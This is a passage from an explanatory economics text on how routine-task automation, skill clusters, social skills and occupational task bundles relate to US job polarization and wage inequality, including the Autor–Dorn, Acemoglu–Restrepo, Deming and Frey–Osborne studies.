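The index ranks these two jobs sensibly, but a high RTI may mean either that a job involves a lot of routine work or just that it involves little of anything else. A job that scored 3 for routine work and 1 on each of the others would have an RTI of 1.10, well above the clerk's, even though its routine score would be half the clerk's. The doubts about the DOT scales also apply to the index.

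Autor and Dorn called an occupation routine-intensive if it was in the third of 1980 employment with the highest RTI. They then calculated the share of workers in such occupations in each of the 722 commuting zones that make up the mainland United States. A commuting zone is a group of counties where most residents also work. As with industries in the 2003 study, they expected cheaper computers to bring the most change to the zones with the most routine work. Because a zone's routine share in 1980 might reflect a temporary local boom, they also ran a test that predicted the share from the zone's mix of industries in 1950, long before computers were cheap.

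In zones with higher routine shares, employers adopted more computers and more workers without college education moved into service jobs. For each extra percentage point of routine employment at the start of a decade, the share of these workers in service jobs grew by roughly an extra tenth of a point over the decade. A zone with a routine share five points higher than another's would thus have gained about half a point more. By comparison, the service share of these workers' hours nationally rose from 12.9 percent in 1980 to 19.8 percent in 2005, an average of almost three points per decade.

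Pay data also support the explanation. Real hourly pay for noncollege workers in service occupations rose about 11 percent nationally over those 25 years, more than in other low-skill occupations, and it rose faster in the zones with more routine work. If displaced workers had moved into service jobs without a rise in demand for their work, pay there should have fallen. Earnings in routine-heavy zones grew most at the top and bottom of the scale, a pattern economists call wage polarization. Autor and Dorn also calculated that most of the national growth at the bottom would not have occurred if service jobs had not changed.

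### The argument over the 2000s

Service jobs continued to grow after 2000, but the pay gains at the bottom didn't last. Some economists concluded that job polarization had never been a good explanation of inequality. In *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt traced occupations' shares of employment back to 1959, long before computers were common at work. The table gives their figures for high-wage occupations.

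| Year | High-wage share of employment | Change since the previous date, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 20.9% | |
| 1969 | 22.4% | +1.5 points |
| 1979 | 25.2% | +2.8 points |
| 1989 | 29.3% | +4.1 points |
| 1999 | 33.0% | +3.7 points |
| 2007 | 34.0% | +1.3 points |

Employment had been growing at the top and shrinking in the middle almost continuously since the 1950s. But pay grew quickly for everyone until the 1970s and became much more unequal only from the 1980s. *Don't Blame the Robots*, a CEPR post about the research, argues that the employment trend is hard to blame for the change in pay because it was "something that didn't change".

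Their own figures don't quite fit that description. The high-wage share grew nearly three times as fast in the 1980s, just as inequality began to rise, as it had in the 1960s. The figures for the 2000s support them better, because growth in high-wage occupations slowed sharply while the pay gap between high earners and everyone else kept widening. A colleague of the three economists went further in a PBS column, listing the high-paid share among those that fell in the 2000s, but the economists' table shows a small rise up to 2007.

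Mishel and colleagues also compared occupations directly. They found little connection between an occupation's employment growth over a decade and its pay growth, or between changes in occupations' pay and changes in the overall distribution of wages. Most of the increase in inequality was among people in the same occupation. This is a problem for explanations of inequality based on movement between occupations. It is less of one for the task approach itself, because the job advertisements described earlier suggest that much of the change in tasks also happens within occupations.

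Low-paid workers' experience in the 2000s was a more direct problem for the theory. The Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States* points out that low-paid occupations grew fastest, yet wages fell for the lowest-paid tenth of workers. If demand for their work had driven this growth, their pay should have risen. Mishel, then the institute's president, took a 2014 conference paper by Autor as an admission that job polarization had not occurred in the 2000s.

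In his 2015 account, Autor found that low-paid jobs had kept growing and middle-paid ones had kept shrinking, but that growth at the top had slowed. He also argued that polarization of jobs need not bring polarization of pay. Computers make managers and doctors more productive but do little for cleaners, and people don't necessarily spend much more on cleaning as they get richer. Cleaning also requires little training, so workers displaced from other jobs can enter it quickly and hold pay down, while a shortage of doctors takes years to relieve. Pay in low-paid jobs still rose in the late 1990s, when employers were short of workers, but it fell after 2000, when they had plenty of applicants.

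This reply is consistent with Acemoglu and Autor's model, in which displaced workers can push down pay in lower-paid jobs. It also makes the theory harder to test. If pay in low-paid jobs can either rise or fall as employment in them grows, then pay is weak evidence of whether computers caused the growth. Autor and Dorn had treated rising pay in service jobs as evidence of demand. Their evidence ends in 2005, and much of the pay growth occurred in the 1990s.

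### Occupations are a poor guide to individual pay

Economists usually measure polarization by ranking occupations by average pay and tracking employment at each rank. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn (2019) objected that a worker's own wage is only weakly linked to the occupation's average. A sales occupation that pays $25 an hour on average may include one worker earning $12 and another earning $60, and the usual method counts both as middle-paid.

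They instead sorted workers in the Current Population Survey by their individual hourly pay, using bands with limits fixed in real terms. On this measure, the share of workers earning middle wages had fallen since 1973 because the share in the top band had grown strongly. The share in the bottom band had slipped slightly.

Hunt and Nunn also found that the usual method misdates the growth of low-wage occupations. Government statisticians redefine occupations from time to time, and a change of code can make a low-paid occupation seem to grow even when nobody has changed jobs. After correcting for this, they found that the share of employment in low-wage occupations rose only between 2002 and 2012. They consider this too late for computers to explain both polarization and rising inequality, because inequality had been growing since around 1980.

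In an earlier check, *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, Lefter and Sand (2011) also found that occupation coding mattered. Using two other methods of making the codes consistent, they found that American employment shifted in much the same way in the 1980s and 1990s. Many accounts had held that employment shifted steadily toward better-paid occupations in the 1980s and began to polarize only in the 1990s.

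Hunt and Nunn's critique has two parts, and the one based on wage bands is weaker. The bands measure people's pay, which depends on many things besides tasks. If every wage rose by 10 percent in real terms, some workers would move up a band even if everyone's work stayed the same. The bottom band can therefore shrink while cleaning and caring jobs grow in number, as long as those jobs come to pay more.

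The finding about occupation codes is more serious because it removes much of the national trend that the theory was meant to explain. It weakens Autor and Dorn's comparison of places less. The codes were redefined for the whole country, so the change would distort differences between commuting zones only if the redefined occupations were concentrated in zones with either more or less routine work than others. This may have happened to some extent.

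### Acemoglu and Restrepo: counting lost tasks by group

Tasks can also be connected to pay without ranking occupations. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated the share of each group's 1980 tasks that machines had since taken over, which they called task displacement, and compared it with the group's change in real pay up to 2016.

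Nobody recorded which tasks each group lost, so they inferred it from 49 industries. When machines take over tasks, a smaller share of an industry's income goes to labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo used the fall in that share, and in a stricter version only the part of the fall that they could predict from the industry's use of robots, specialized machinery and software. They assumed that the losses fell on routine occupations, and on every group in an industry's routine occupations at the same rate. A group's displacement is the sum, over all industries, of three numbers multiplied together:

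1. the share of the group's pay that it earned in the industry
2. the share of that pay that came from routine occupations, divided by the average for all workers in the industry
3. the percentage fall in labor's share of the industry's income because of automation

The table applies this to two invented groups.

| Group and industry | Share of group's pay | Routine work relative to industry average | Fall in labor's share | Displacement |
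|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates in car making | 40% | 1.5 | 20% | 12% |
| Non-graduates in retail | 60% | 1.0 | 5% | 3% |
| Graduates in car making | 10% | 0.5 | 20% | 1% |
| Graduates in consulting | 90% | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The non-graduates lose 15 percent of their tasks and the graduates lose 1 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points. In the real data, a group with 10 percentage points more displacement had about 16 percent lower wage growth over the whole period. At that rate, the 14-point gap would correspond to a difference in wage growth of about 22 percent.

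Acemoglu and Restrepo found that task displacement accounted for between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980, depending on what else they controlled for. The higher figure comes from comparing pay with displacement alone. The relationship remained when they compared groups with the same education, and when they controlled for falling union membership and firms' growing power to set prices. Without these controls, the relationship could have reflected education or the decline of unions, since people with less education did more routine work and the decline of unions hurt many of the same people.

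These percentages cover only differences between the 500 groups' average wages. They leave out inequality among people of the same sex, age, education, ethnicity and birthplace, which also grew a great deal. Mishel and colleagues observed that inequality rose mostly within occupations. Their observation is compatible with the estimate, because people in the same occupation can belong to different demographic groups, but the estimate doesn't explain all of the rise they observed.

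Comparing groups can't show whether automation lowered any group's real pay. To estimate that, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of the whole economy that includes the gains from cheaper production and the competition from displaced workers looking for other tasks. They estimated that automation lowered the real pay of men without a high-school diploma by about 9 percent between 1980 and 2016, and that of women without one by about 2 percent. The productivity gains were modest because a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker can take over the whole task while adding little to output. In the invented economy of 100 workers, total income had to rise by about 11 percent to keep low-skill workers' pay from falling.

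EPI complained in response to Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 research that people were eager to believe automation was behind poor wage growth "despite so little evidence". Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 estimates provide much more evidence, but still depend on the assumption that routine workers bear the losses when labor's share falls. They imposed that assumption on the data and couldn't observe whether it was true.

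Acemoglu and Restrepo also have an answer to the point that occupations were changing long before inequality rose. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they estimated that before the late 1980s, new kinds of work for people appeared about as fast as machines took over existing tasks. After that, machines took over tasks faster and new work appeared more slowly. If so, a similar movement out of middle-paid jobs could have done little harm to pay in the 1960s but a lot in the 1990s.

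### Polarization since 2010

Recent American figures no longer show polarization in its original form. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) follows occupations back to 1880 and finds that employment has lately been falling in low- and middle-paid occupations and growing in high-paid ones. Growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, while retail sales jobs fell by a quarter between 2013 and 2023. Hunt and Nunn also found no growth in low-wage occupations after 2012.

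The question is less settled outside the United States. *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment* (2025), a study of Chinese firms, still describes polarization as the pattern in developed economies since the 1990s, with the automation of routine tasks as a main cause. But it bases this description on studies from 2014 and earlier, plus one from 2018, so it is evidence of what economists commonly believe, not of how employment has changed since then.

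Two studies from 2026 examine changes in tasks and pay without testing for polarization. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) measures how much an occupation's tasks overlap with those of other occupations, and finds that wages grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks became less distinctive between 1977 and 2018. This source of low pay is different from automation, and the routine index doesn't measure it.

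*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) covers 281 cognitive occupations from 2019 to 2025 and separates carrying out work (execution) from judging it (evaluation). Occupations with more execution had slower job growth but faster growth in average pay. Those with an execution share 10 percentage points higher had average pay growth about 1 percent higher. More routine occupations also had slightly faster pay growth, the opposite of what the task model predicts for workers whose tasks machines take over. But average pay also rises when the lowest-paid people in an occupation lose their jobs, even if nobody who remains gets a raise, and the study's wage data can't distinguish this effect from actual raises.

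## Which groups of skills are well paid

Cleaning and legal work are both nonroutine but pay differently, so the split between routine and nonroutine tasks is a poor guide to pay. Several researchers have instead used O\*NET's data on skills to study which skills occur in the same jobs and what those jobs pay.

### Grouping skills by the jobs they share

Ahmad Alabdulkareem, Morgan Frank and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm to group the skills so that they wouldn't have to decide in advance which were "cognitive" or "routine". *The Complexity of the Future of Work* (Frank, 2019) describes the method. The team took O\*NET's importance ratings for 161 skills, abilities and other items in 672 occupations and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

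Raw ratings don't distinguish jobs well, because nearly every job involves skills such as identifying objects and talking to supervisors. The team therefore calculated each occupation's relative advantage in each skill, which is the skill's share of the occupation's total rating divided by its share of the total for all occupations. A result above 1 means the occupation relies on the skill more than usual. Economists use the same measure to identify a country's main exports.

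The table shows invented ratings for four occupations and three skills, with the relative advantage in brackets.

| Occupation | Negotiation | Persuasion | Stamina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manager | 0.6 (1.33) | 0.6 (1.14) | 0.3 (0.57) |
| Lawyer | 0.7 (1.56) | 0.6 (1.14) | 0.2 (0.38) |
| Waiter | 0.3 (0.67) | 0.6 (1.14) | 0.6 (1.14) |
| Roofer | 0.2 (0.44) | 0.3 (0.57) | 1.0 (1.90) |

Negotiation makes up 0.6 of the sales manager's total of 1.5, or 40 percent. Across all four jobs it makes up 1.8 out of 6, or 30 percent, so the sales manager's relative advantage is 40 / 30 = 1.33.

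The team then measured how often two skills occur together. For each pair, they divided the number of occupations with a relative advantage in both skills by the number with an advantage in the more common one. Two of the four jobs have an advantage in negotiation, three in persuasion, and two in both, so that pair scores 2/3, or 0.67. Only the waiter has an advantage in both persuasion and stamina, so that pair scores 1/3. Negotiation and stamina score 0 because no job has an advantage in both.

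Across all 161 items, this gives a network in which high-scoring pairs have strong links. The team then ran an algorithm that looks for groups of skills linked more strongly to each other than to the rest. It wasn't told how many groups to find, and it found two. The social-cognitive cluster includes complex problem solving, negotiation, persuasion and mathematics, and the sensory-physical cluster includes stamina, manual dexterity and peripheral vision. Autor, who wasn't involved in the study, told Nature Asia (2018) that the result suggests the clustering is "a pervasive and robust feature of the data".

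The split between groups of skills calls for a little caution because relative advantage is based on shares. Shares add up to 100 percent, so an occupation that relies unusually heavily on some skills must rely less than usual on others, which tends to push skills into opposing groups. Frank reports that the split is significantly stronger than in a randomized comparison, so the use of shares probably doesn't fully explain it.

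The result may also depend on which part of O\*NET researchers use. *Inferring Networks of Interdependent Labor Skills to Illuminate Urban Economic Structure* links skills that occur together in American cities. Its network of 161 O\*NET items also has two clusters, but a network built from several hundred more detailed work activities has little overall structure. The two clusters may therefore describe broad human capacities better than they describe the specific activities people do at work.

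### How the clusters relate to pay

The team placed each occupation between the clusters by its cognitive fraction, which is the sum of its social-cognitive ratings divided by the sum of all its ratings. If negotiation and persuasion are the social-cognitive skills in the table above, the sales manager's fraction is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8 and the roofer's is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. In the real data, occupations with a higher fraction tended to pay more, with a correlation of 0.42. Frank also compared how much of the variation in annual pay across occupations could be explained by different measures.

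| Measures used to predict an occupation's pay | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Reliance on routine work | 12% |
| Workers' education | 12% |
| Cognitive fraction | 15% |
| Sum of all skill ratings | 30% |
| Cognitive fraction and sum of all ratings | 46% |
| All four measures | 49% |

The sum of all of a job's skill ratings explains twice as much of the variation in pay as the cognitive fraction does. Both help explain pay, but the total amount of skill a job requires matters more than which cluster the skills come from. The clustering method can't detect differences in the total because relative advantage depends only on shares.

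The table doesn't establish Alabdulkareem's claim, made to Nature Asia, that a job's skills predict pay better than its educational requirements do. Frank describes the education variables as the number of workers in an occupation with each qualification, so they depend on the occupation's size as well as on how educated its workers are. Using the proportion of workers with a degree would be a fairer test.

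The team also argued that the gap between the clusters holds workers back. They followed about 5,400 people who changed occupations between 2014 and 2015. Those who started in the most physical occupations tended to move to somewhat more cognitive ones, but the change was smaller than if they had chosen their next job at random. Alabdulkareem compared the job market to a ladder with many middle rungs missing. *Skillscape*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the research, describes people in mixed occupations as stuck between the two sets of skills.

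The evidence is better for the first part of the claim than for the second. People who started in mixed occupations moved further than random choice would predict, which is hard to reconcile with being stuck. The team relied on the peak in employment in the middle of the cognitive scale, but that peak could exist simply because employers need a lot of people for mixed jobs.

### Social skills and the trading of tasks

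The social-cognitive cluster includes both mathematics and negotiation, but demand for jobs that use these skills has not changed in the same way. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) found that the share of American employment in jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points between 1980 and 2012, while the share in jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but less social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Pay also rose faster in the more social occupations, and employment and pay grew especially strongly in occupations that required a lot of both skills.

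Many of the shrinking jobs were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The STEM share of employment fell by 0.12 percentage points between 2000 and 2012, after growing by 1.33 points over the previous two decades, while the share in other managerial and professional jobs grew by 2.87 points. Deming, Ong and Summers later found that STEM jobs grew rapidly from 2010 to 2024, so the contrast might be weaker in newer data.

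Deming explains the value of social skills with a model in which workers trade tasks, much as countries trade goods. Suppose two analysts each have to produce a report. Ana needs one hour for the statistics and three for the writing, while Ben needs three for the statistics and one for the writing. Each works four hours if they work alone, but only two if Ana does the statistics for both reports and Ben does the writing.

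In the model, however, coordination uses up some of the work whenever a task changes hands. Each worker has a level of social skill between 0 and 1, and the product of the two workers' levels, S, is the fraction of traded work that remains. If S is 2/3, Ana must work 1.5 hours to give Ben one hour's worth of statistics. She then works 2.5 hours in all, still much less than the four she would work without trading. If S is 1/3, she needs three hours for Ben's statistics and one for her own, so trading saves nothing.

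Deming's full model has an unlimited number of small tasks. The share that workers don't trade, and do for themselves, is

share not traded = −ln(S) / θ

where θ measures how much a worker's relative productivity varies from task to task. With S at 2/3 and θ at 1, workers keep 41 percent of tasks to themselves. If θ is 2, so that their strengths differ more, they keep only 20 percent. With θ at 1 and S below about 0.37, they don't trade at all.

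Deming interprets θ as a measure of how varied and unpredictable a job is. Programmers may use a lot of cognitive skill while following explicit rules, whereas managers face different problems from day to day and gain more from handing tasks to other people. The model predicts that social skills pay better in nonroutine jobs and become more valuable as work gets less routine. It also predicts that social and cognitive skills reinforce each other, because someone who is more productive has more to trade. Deming couldn't measure θ directly, so he used O\*NET's ratings of routineness.

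The tests used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same Americans for many years. Both kinds of skill were associated with higher pay, and each was worth more to people who also had the other. Workers with better social skills tended to move into nonroutine occupations, and their pay rose more when they did. This difference in pay gains comes from comparing the same person in different jobs, so it can't be due to some people always earning more. Social skills did not pay better in math-intensive occupations, even though jobs combining math and social skills had grown strongly.

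Deming then compared two cohorts at ages 25 to 33, one that entered the labor market in the mid-1980s and one that entered in the mid-2000s. Social skills were a significantly stronger predictor of full-time work and pay in the later cohort, even after Deming allowed for rising education and women's greater participation in paid work.

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, used the same surveys and found that the growing return to social skills had gone largely to college-educated workers. Deming's model predicts roughly this if college graduates have more cognitive skill on average. The finding is also a reason to doubt that training in social skills alone would help people with less education as much.

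### Specialized skills that depend on general ones

The two clusters show which skills occur together, but not whether one skill depends on another. In *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues tried to work out which skills depend on others. They first sorted 120 O\*NET items by how widely occupations need them. The 31 general skills, such as oral expression and critical thinking, had a median required level of 3.34 on O\*NET's level scale. The 46 specific skills, such as programming and fine arts, had a median of 0.87, because most jobs hardly need them, though a few need a high level. The other 43 were in between.

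Hosseinioun and colleagues then looked for lopsided relationships between skills. Suppose that 60 out of 100 occupations need mathematics, 10 need programming, and 9 need both. Then 90 percent of the occupations that need programming also need mathematics, but only 15 percent of those that need mathematics also need programming. They would infer that programming depends on mathematics.

The percentages are not enough to support that inference. The paper is wrong that two unrelated skills would have equal percentages. If mathematics and programming were unrelated, about 6 of the 100 occupations would need both. Then 60 percent of programming jobs would need mathematics, but only 10 percent of mathematics jobs would need programming, because mathematics is more common.

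They also used statistical filters and a second measure that avoids this problem. The second measure starts with how nested the whole economy is, meaning how consistently rarer skills appear in jobs that also need common ones. To test a skill, they reassigned it to random occupations 5,000 times, keeping the number of occupations that needed it the same. They called the skill nested if the real pattern was more nested than the shuffled ones. Programming and negotiation are nested. Repairing is unnested, since it tends to occur with other specialized skills and depends little on general ones.

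Occupations that need more nested skills pay more overall, and those that need more unnested skills pay less, which appears to fit the two-cluster pattern. But when Hosseinioun and colleagues compared occupations with similar general skill requirements, nearly all of the premium for nested skills disappeared, and the penalty for unnested skills became a premium.

A skill can carry a pay penalty across all jobs but a premium among jobs that need similar levels of general skills. Suppose that an office manager earns $70,000, a mechanic $50,000 and a porter $40,000, and that only the mechanic repairs things. The other two earn $55,000 on average, so repairing seems to lower pay by $5,000. But the mechanic and the porter both need few general skills, and between those two, repairing adds $10,000.

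This changes the likely explanation for the low pay of sensory-physical jobs, to the extent that their skills resemble repairing. Employers do seem to pay for such skills, but the jobs that use them often require little of the reading, speaking and reasoning associated with higher pay. Similarly, most of the apparent value of specialized cognitive skills may come from the general skills they depend on.

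More than 70 million job changes recorded in résumés fit this account. As people changed jobs, the general and nested skill requirements of their work rose together, mostly during the first five moves. Registered nurses who become nurse practitioners, for example, need more knowledge of medicine, biology and chemistry, as well as stronger general skills. However, the data describe occupations, and Hosseinioun and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred what individuals learn. A job may require two skills even if neither has to be learned before the other.

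General skills don't guarantee higher pay either. In most of the ethnic groups studied, women's occupations required more education and more general skills than men's but fewer nested skills, and women earned less. Allowing for irregular hours and overtime reduced the gap in nested skills by more than a third. Some of the apparent difference in skill is therefore connected with who can work long or unpredictable hours.

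### Asking workers about their own tasks

All the occupation-level comparisons treat everyone with the same job title alike. Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, used a survey that asked individual Americans about their work, the same one whose question on repetitive tasks had misled Autor about which jobs were routine. The main sample had 1,333 workers in 241 occupations. They combined the answers into three scales:

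- **Abstract tasks:** the longest document the person usually reads at work, how often they use high-school mathematics or solve problems that take at least half an hour, and how much of the day they spend supervising others.
- **Routine tasks:** how much of the day goes on short, repetitive tasks, and whether the person has no face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or students.
- **Manual tasks:** how much of the day the person spends on physical work, such as standing, operating machinery or making things by hand.

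Occupation accounted for about 53 percent of the differences between workers in abstract tasks, 48 percent in routine tasks and 62 percent in manual tasks. The rest reflects differences among people in the same occupation and errors in their answers. These figures somewhat overstate the importance of occupation, because with so many occupations and so few people in each, occupation would appear to explain about 18 percent of the differences even if people answered at random. Some differences within occupations were systematic. People who answered the survey in Spanish did far fewer abstract tasks than others with the same occupation and education, and women did more routine tasks than men in the same occupation.

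Tasks also predicted pay. The three scales together accounted for 30 percent of the variation in hourly wages, compared with 39 percent for education, experience and demographic characteristics, and 61 percent for occupation. The next table gives the difference in pay, in log points, associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on each scale.

| Scale | All workers | Workers in the same occupation | Same occupation and similar personal characteristics |
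|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | +20 | +7 | +7 |
| Routine | −10 | −3 | −1 |
| Manual | −19 | −15 | −11 |

Most of the link between abstract tasks and pay reflects differences between occupations, but a third of it remains among people with the same job title. The figures for routine tasks in the last two columns are not statistically significant. Autor and Handel couldn't completely rule out that some unmeasured trait makes people both earn more and describe their work as more abstract, but they doubted this was the main explanation.

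The survey and O\*NET give opposite results for manual work. Workers who reported more manual tasks earned less, but occupations that scored higher on a manual scale built from O\*NET paid more after controlling for the other scales. The O\*NET scale includes manual dexterity and spatial orientation, whereas the survey measured only how much of the day was physical. Whether "manual work" pays badly can therefore depend on whether researchers measure manual skill, such as a surgeon's, or time spent on physical activity, such as a cashier's hours of standing.

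### Why a wage coefficient isn't a price

Autor and Handel argue that workers sell their tasks as a bundle, so the table's figure of minus 11 log points for manual tasks isn't the price of those tasks. A flight attendant, for example, has to do both the physical and the interpersonal parts of the job, and can't sell the first to an airline and the second to a law firm. Each occupation can also value the same task differently.

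In their model, a worker's log wage in an occupation is a base amount plus, for each task, the worker's ability multiplied by the occupation's reward for that ability. Each worker chooses the occupation that pays the most for their whole bundle of abilities. For simplicity, the example below uses dollars instead of logs. Office work pays $12 an hour, plus $6 for each unit of abstract ability and $1 for each unit of manual ability. Building work pays $20 an hour, plus $1 for each unit of abstract ability and $2 for each unit of manual ability.

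| Worker | Abstract ability | Manual ability | Office pay | Building pay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | 0 | 3 | $15 | $26 | Building |
| Bea | 2 | 3 | $27 | $28 | Building |
| Cal | 4 | 0 | $36 | $24 | Office |

A researcher who knew only the three workers' abilities and actual pay would find that one equation fits them perfectly:

pay = 32 + 1 × abstract − 2 × manual

Manual ability seems to reduce pay by $2 an hour per unit, even though it raises pay in both occupations. The equation also puts the value of abstract ability at $1 per unit, although it is worth $6 in an office. If Cal became stronger without losing any abstract ability, he would earn more, but the equation predicts he would earn less. The equation is wrong because the people with the most manual ability have chosen the occupation that rewards abstract ability less.

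The model can't be tested very strictly with this survey. It implies that no occupation can be better than another in every respect, because nobody would choose the worse one. Occupations that pay more for one task should therefore tend to pay less for another or have lower base pay. Autor and Handel estimated the rewards separately in 91 occupations and found that those that paid well for abstract tasks tended to pay less for manual and routine ones. Three of the six relationships were negative and one of those was highly significant, but they calculated that chance alone would produce at least one such result about 14 percent of the time.

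They also ran tests, which they called exploratory, of whether workers choose occupations that reward what they are good at. If so, a task should pay better in occupations where people do a lot of it. They found this pattern for routine tasks, but it weakened after they allowed for education and experience, and the result for the three tasks together was no longer statistically significant.

Research outside the United States has used the same approach. Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella (2020) extended the analysis to 20 countries in *Tasks, Occupations and Wages in OECD Countries*. Gülser and Yılmaz found in *Job polarization*, a study of Türkiye, that a task's value depends on the occupation in which people do it.

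### Selection, licensing and bargaining power

Even a correct measure of what an occupation pays for a task would not show how much of that pay is a return to skill, partly because workers select their occupations. People who expect to do well at negotiating go into jobs that need it, so their high pay partly reflects abilities they would have had in any job. Deming compares the same people before and after they change occupations, which removes the effect of abilities that stay fixed. But people tend to move when they have a particularly good offer, so the comparison still includes the effect of timing.

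Licensing also raises pay, by limiting who can enter an occupation. Suppose that licensed electricians earn $30 an hour and maintenance workers earn $22, and that O\*NET rates the electricians as more skilled. Part of the $8 difference may come from skill and part from the license, but a regression of pay on skill ratings alone would attribute all of it to skill. Since doctors and lawyers also need licenses, leaving licensing out probably makes social-cognitive skills look more valuable than they are. Comparing states that license an occupation with states that don't would help separate the two effects, provided that the work and the workers are otherwise similar.

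Bargaining power can bias the comparison in either direction. A strong union can win higher pay for factory workers without changing their skills, which would make physical skills look more valuable. An employer with few local competitors can pay nurses less than their work is worth. Researchers can look for these effects by comparing union and nonunion workers, or towns with many and few employers, within the same occupation. Equitable Growth's *Why do some jobs pay better than others?*, which relates pay to O\*NET's descriptions of jobs, notes that wages depend on policy as well as on the content of the work.

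Pay also compensates people for unpleasant or dangerous conditions. Loggers earn more than the skill network predicts, which Alabdulkareem attributed to the hazards of the job. Conversely, people accept lower pay for work they enjoy. Deming points out that interactive jobs should therefore pay less than others if sociable people liked them and employers placed no value on social skill. Those jobs have instead grown in both number and pay, which is better evidence that employers value social skill than high pay alone.

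## Frey and Osborne (2013): 47 percent of US jobs at high risk

O\*NET's ratings for skills like negotiation and originality help explain why some occupations pay better than others. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) used several of the same ratings to estimate which occupations computers could take over. They calculated a probability of automation for each of 702 American occupations and found that 47 percent of employment was in occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more. Coelli and Borland, who examined the study's method and tested it against employment data, report that other publications had cited the study more than 4,100 times by August 2019.

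### From routine tasks to susceptible tasks

By October 2010, Google had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves, and software was getting better at reading handwriting. Autor, Levy and Murnane had called both tasks nonroutine in 2003. Frey and Osborne argued that programmers no longer needed to know the rules behind a task, because machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) could do it if given enough examples. For instance, Google measured and improved its translations using United Nations documents, which are translated into six languages.

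They therefore kept the 2003 production function but changed what the two kinds of labor mean:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−b) × L_NS^b

L_S is labor in tasks that are susceptible to computers, L_NS is labor in tasks that aren't, and C is computer capital. The equation works as before, but the first kind of labor now includes far more than routine work. The only tasks left outside it are those that run into one of three engineering bottlenecks:

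L_NS = L_PM + L_C + L_SI

The bottlenecks to automation are tasks that require perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence, with each type added up over the whole economy. Frey and Osborne thought it was already largely possible to automate almost any other task, given enough data.

The equation explains why the bottlenecks should matter, but it is not used to calculate the 47 percent. That figure comes from a separate statistical exercise and does not depend on the price of computers.

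### The three bottlenecks

| Bottleneck | What was hard for machines in 2013 | O\*NET variables |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Recognizing objects in clutter, handling irregular shapes, recovering after dropping something | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Telling which new ideas are any good | Originality; fine arts |
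| Social intelligence | Recognizing emotions as they happen and responding sensibly | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Engineers can sometimes get around the first bottleneck by simplifying a robot's surroundings, though this is harder in people's homes. Kiva Systems, a robot maker that Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could always determine their location. Builders can make parts of a house in a factory, where robots aren't exposed to weather or uneven ground.

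Frey and Osborne thought the main difficulty in automating creative work was stating what makes a new idea valuable clearly enough to put it into a program, when people disagree about this and change their minds. They were less concerned about novelty, because programs had already produced thousands of drawings and composed music in the style of particular composers. Social intelligence was difficult to automate even in typed conversations. Programs entered in the Loebner Prize, an annual competition, had so far failed to convince judges that they were human.

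Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to replace people in any of these three kinds of work over the next decade or two.

### Labelling 70 occupations

The classifier needed examples of occupations that computers could and couldn't do, so Frey and Osborne labeled 70 by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop in Oxford. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about. For each one, they read O\*NET's job description and task list and judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, assuming plenty of relevant data was available. An occupation got a 1 if they thought equipment could do all of its tasks, after some simplification if necessary, and a 0 otherwise.

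They gave 37 occupations a 1 and 33 a 0. Coelli and Borland list the labels according to the 2003 categories, which gives these totals:

| Kind of occupation | Automatable (1) | Not automatable (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | 9 | 0 |
| Routine manual | 10 | 1 |
| Nonroutine cognitive | 13 | 24 |
| Nonroutine manual | 5 | 8 |

Plumbers were the only routine occupation labeled 0, so the labels follow the old distinction closely. The main exceptions are the 18 nonroutine occupations labeled 1, including accountants, loan officers and fast-food cooks. The categories are rough, however, because Coelli and Borland assigned whole groups of occupations to each one. Taxi and bus drivers therefore count as routine, even though the 2003 study treated driving as nonroutine.

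### How the classifier works

Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier to extend the labels to the other occupations. It starts from the assumption that occupations with similar ratings should get similar scores. To score an occupation, it compares the nine O\*NET ratings with those of each labelled occupation and gives the most similar ones the most influence. In the version they chose, similarity falls off with the square of the distance:

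similarity = e^(−d²/2)

Here d is the distance between two occupations' ratings, in suitable units. At a distance of 1 the similarity is 0.61, at 2 it is 0.14 and at 3 it is 0.01. Occupations labelled 1 pull the score f above zero, and those labelled 0 pull it below. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a score near zero.

A logistic function then turns the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

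A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a score of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a score of −0.85 gives 0.30. Since 70 examples leave each score uncertain, the classifier averages the probability over the range of plausible scores, which brings the result somewhat closer to 0.5.

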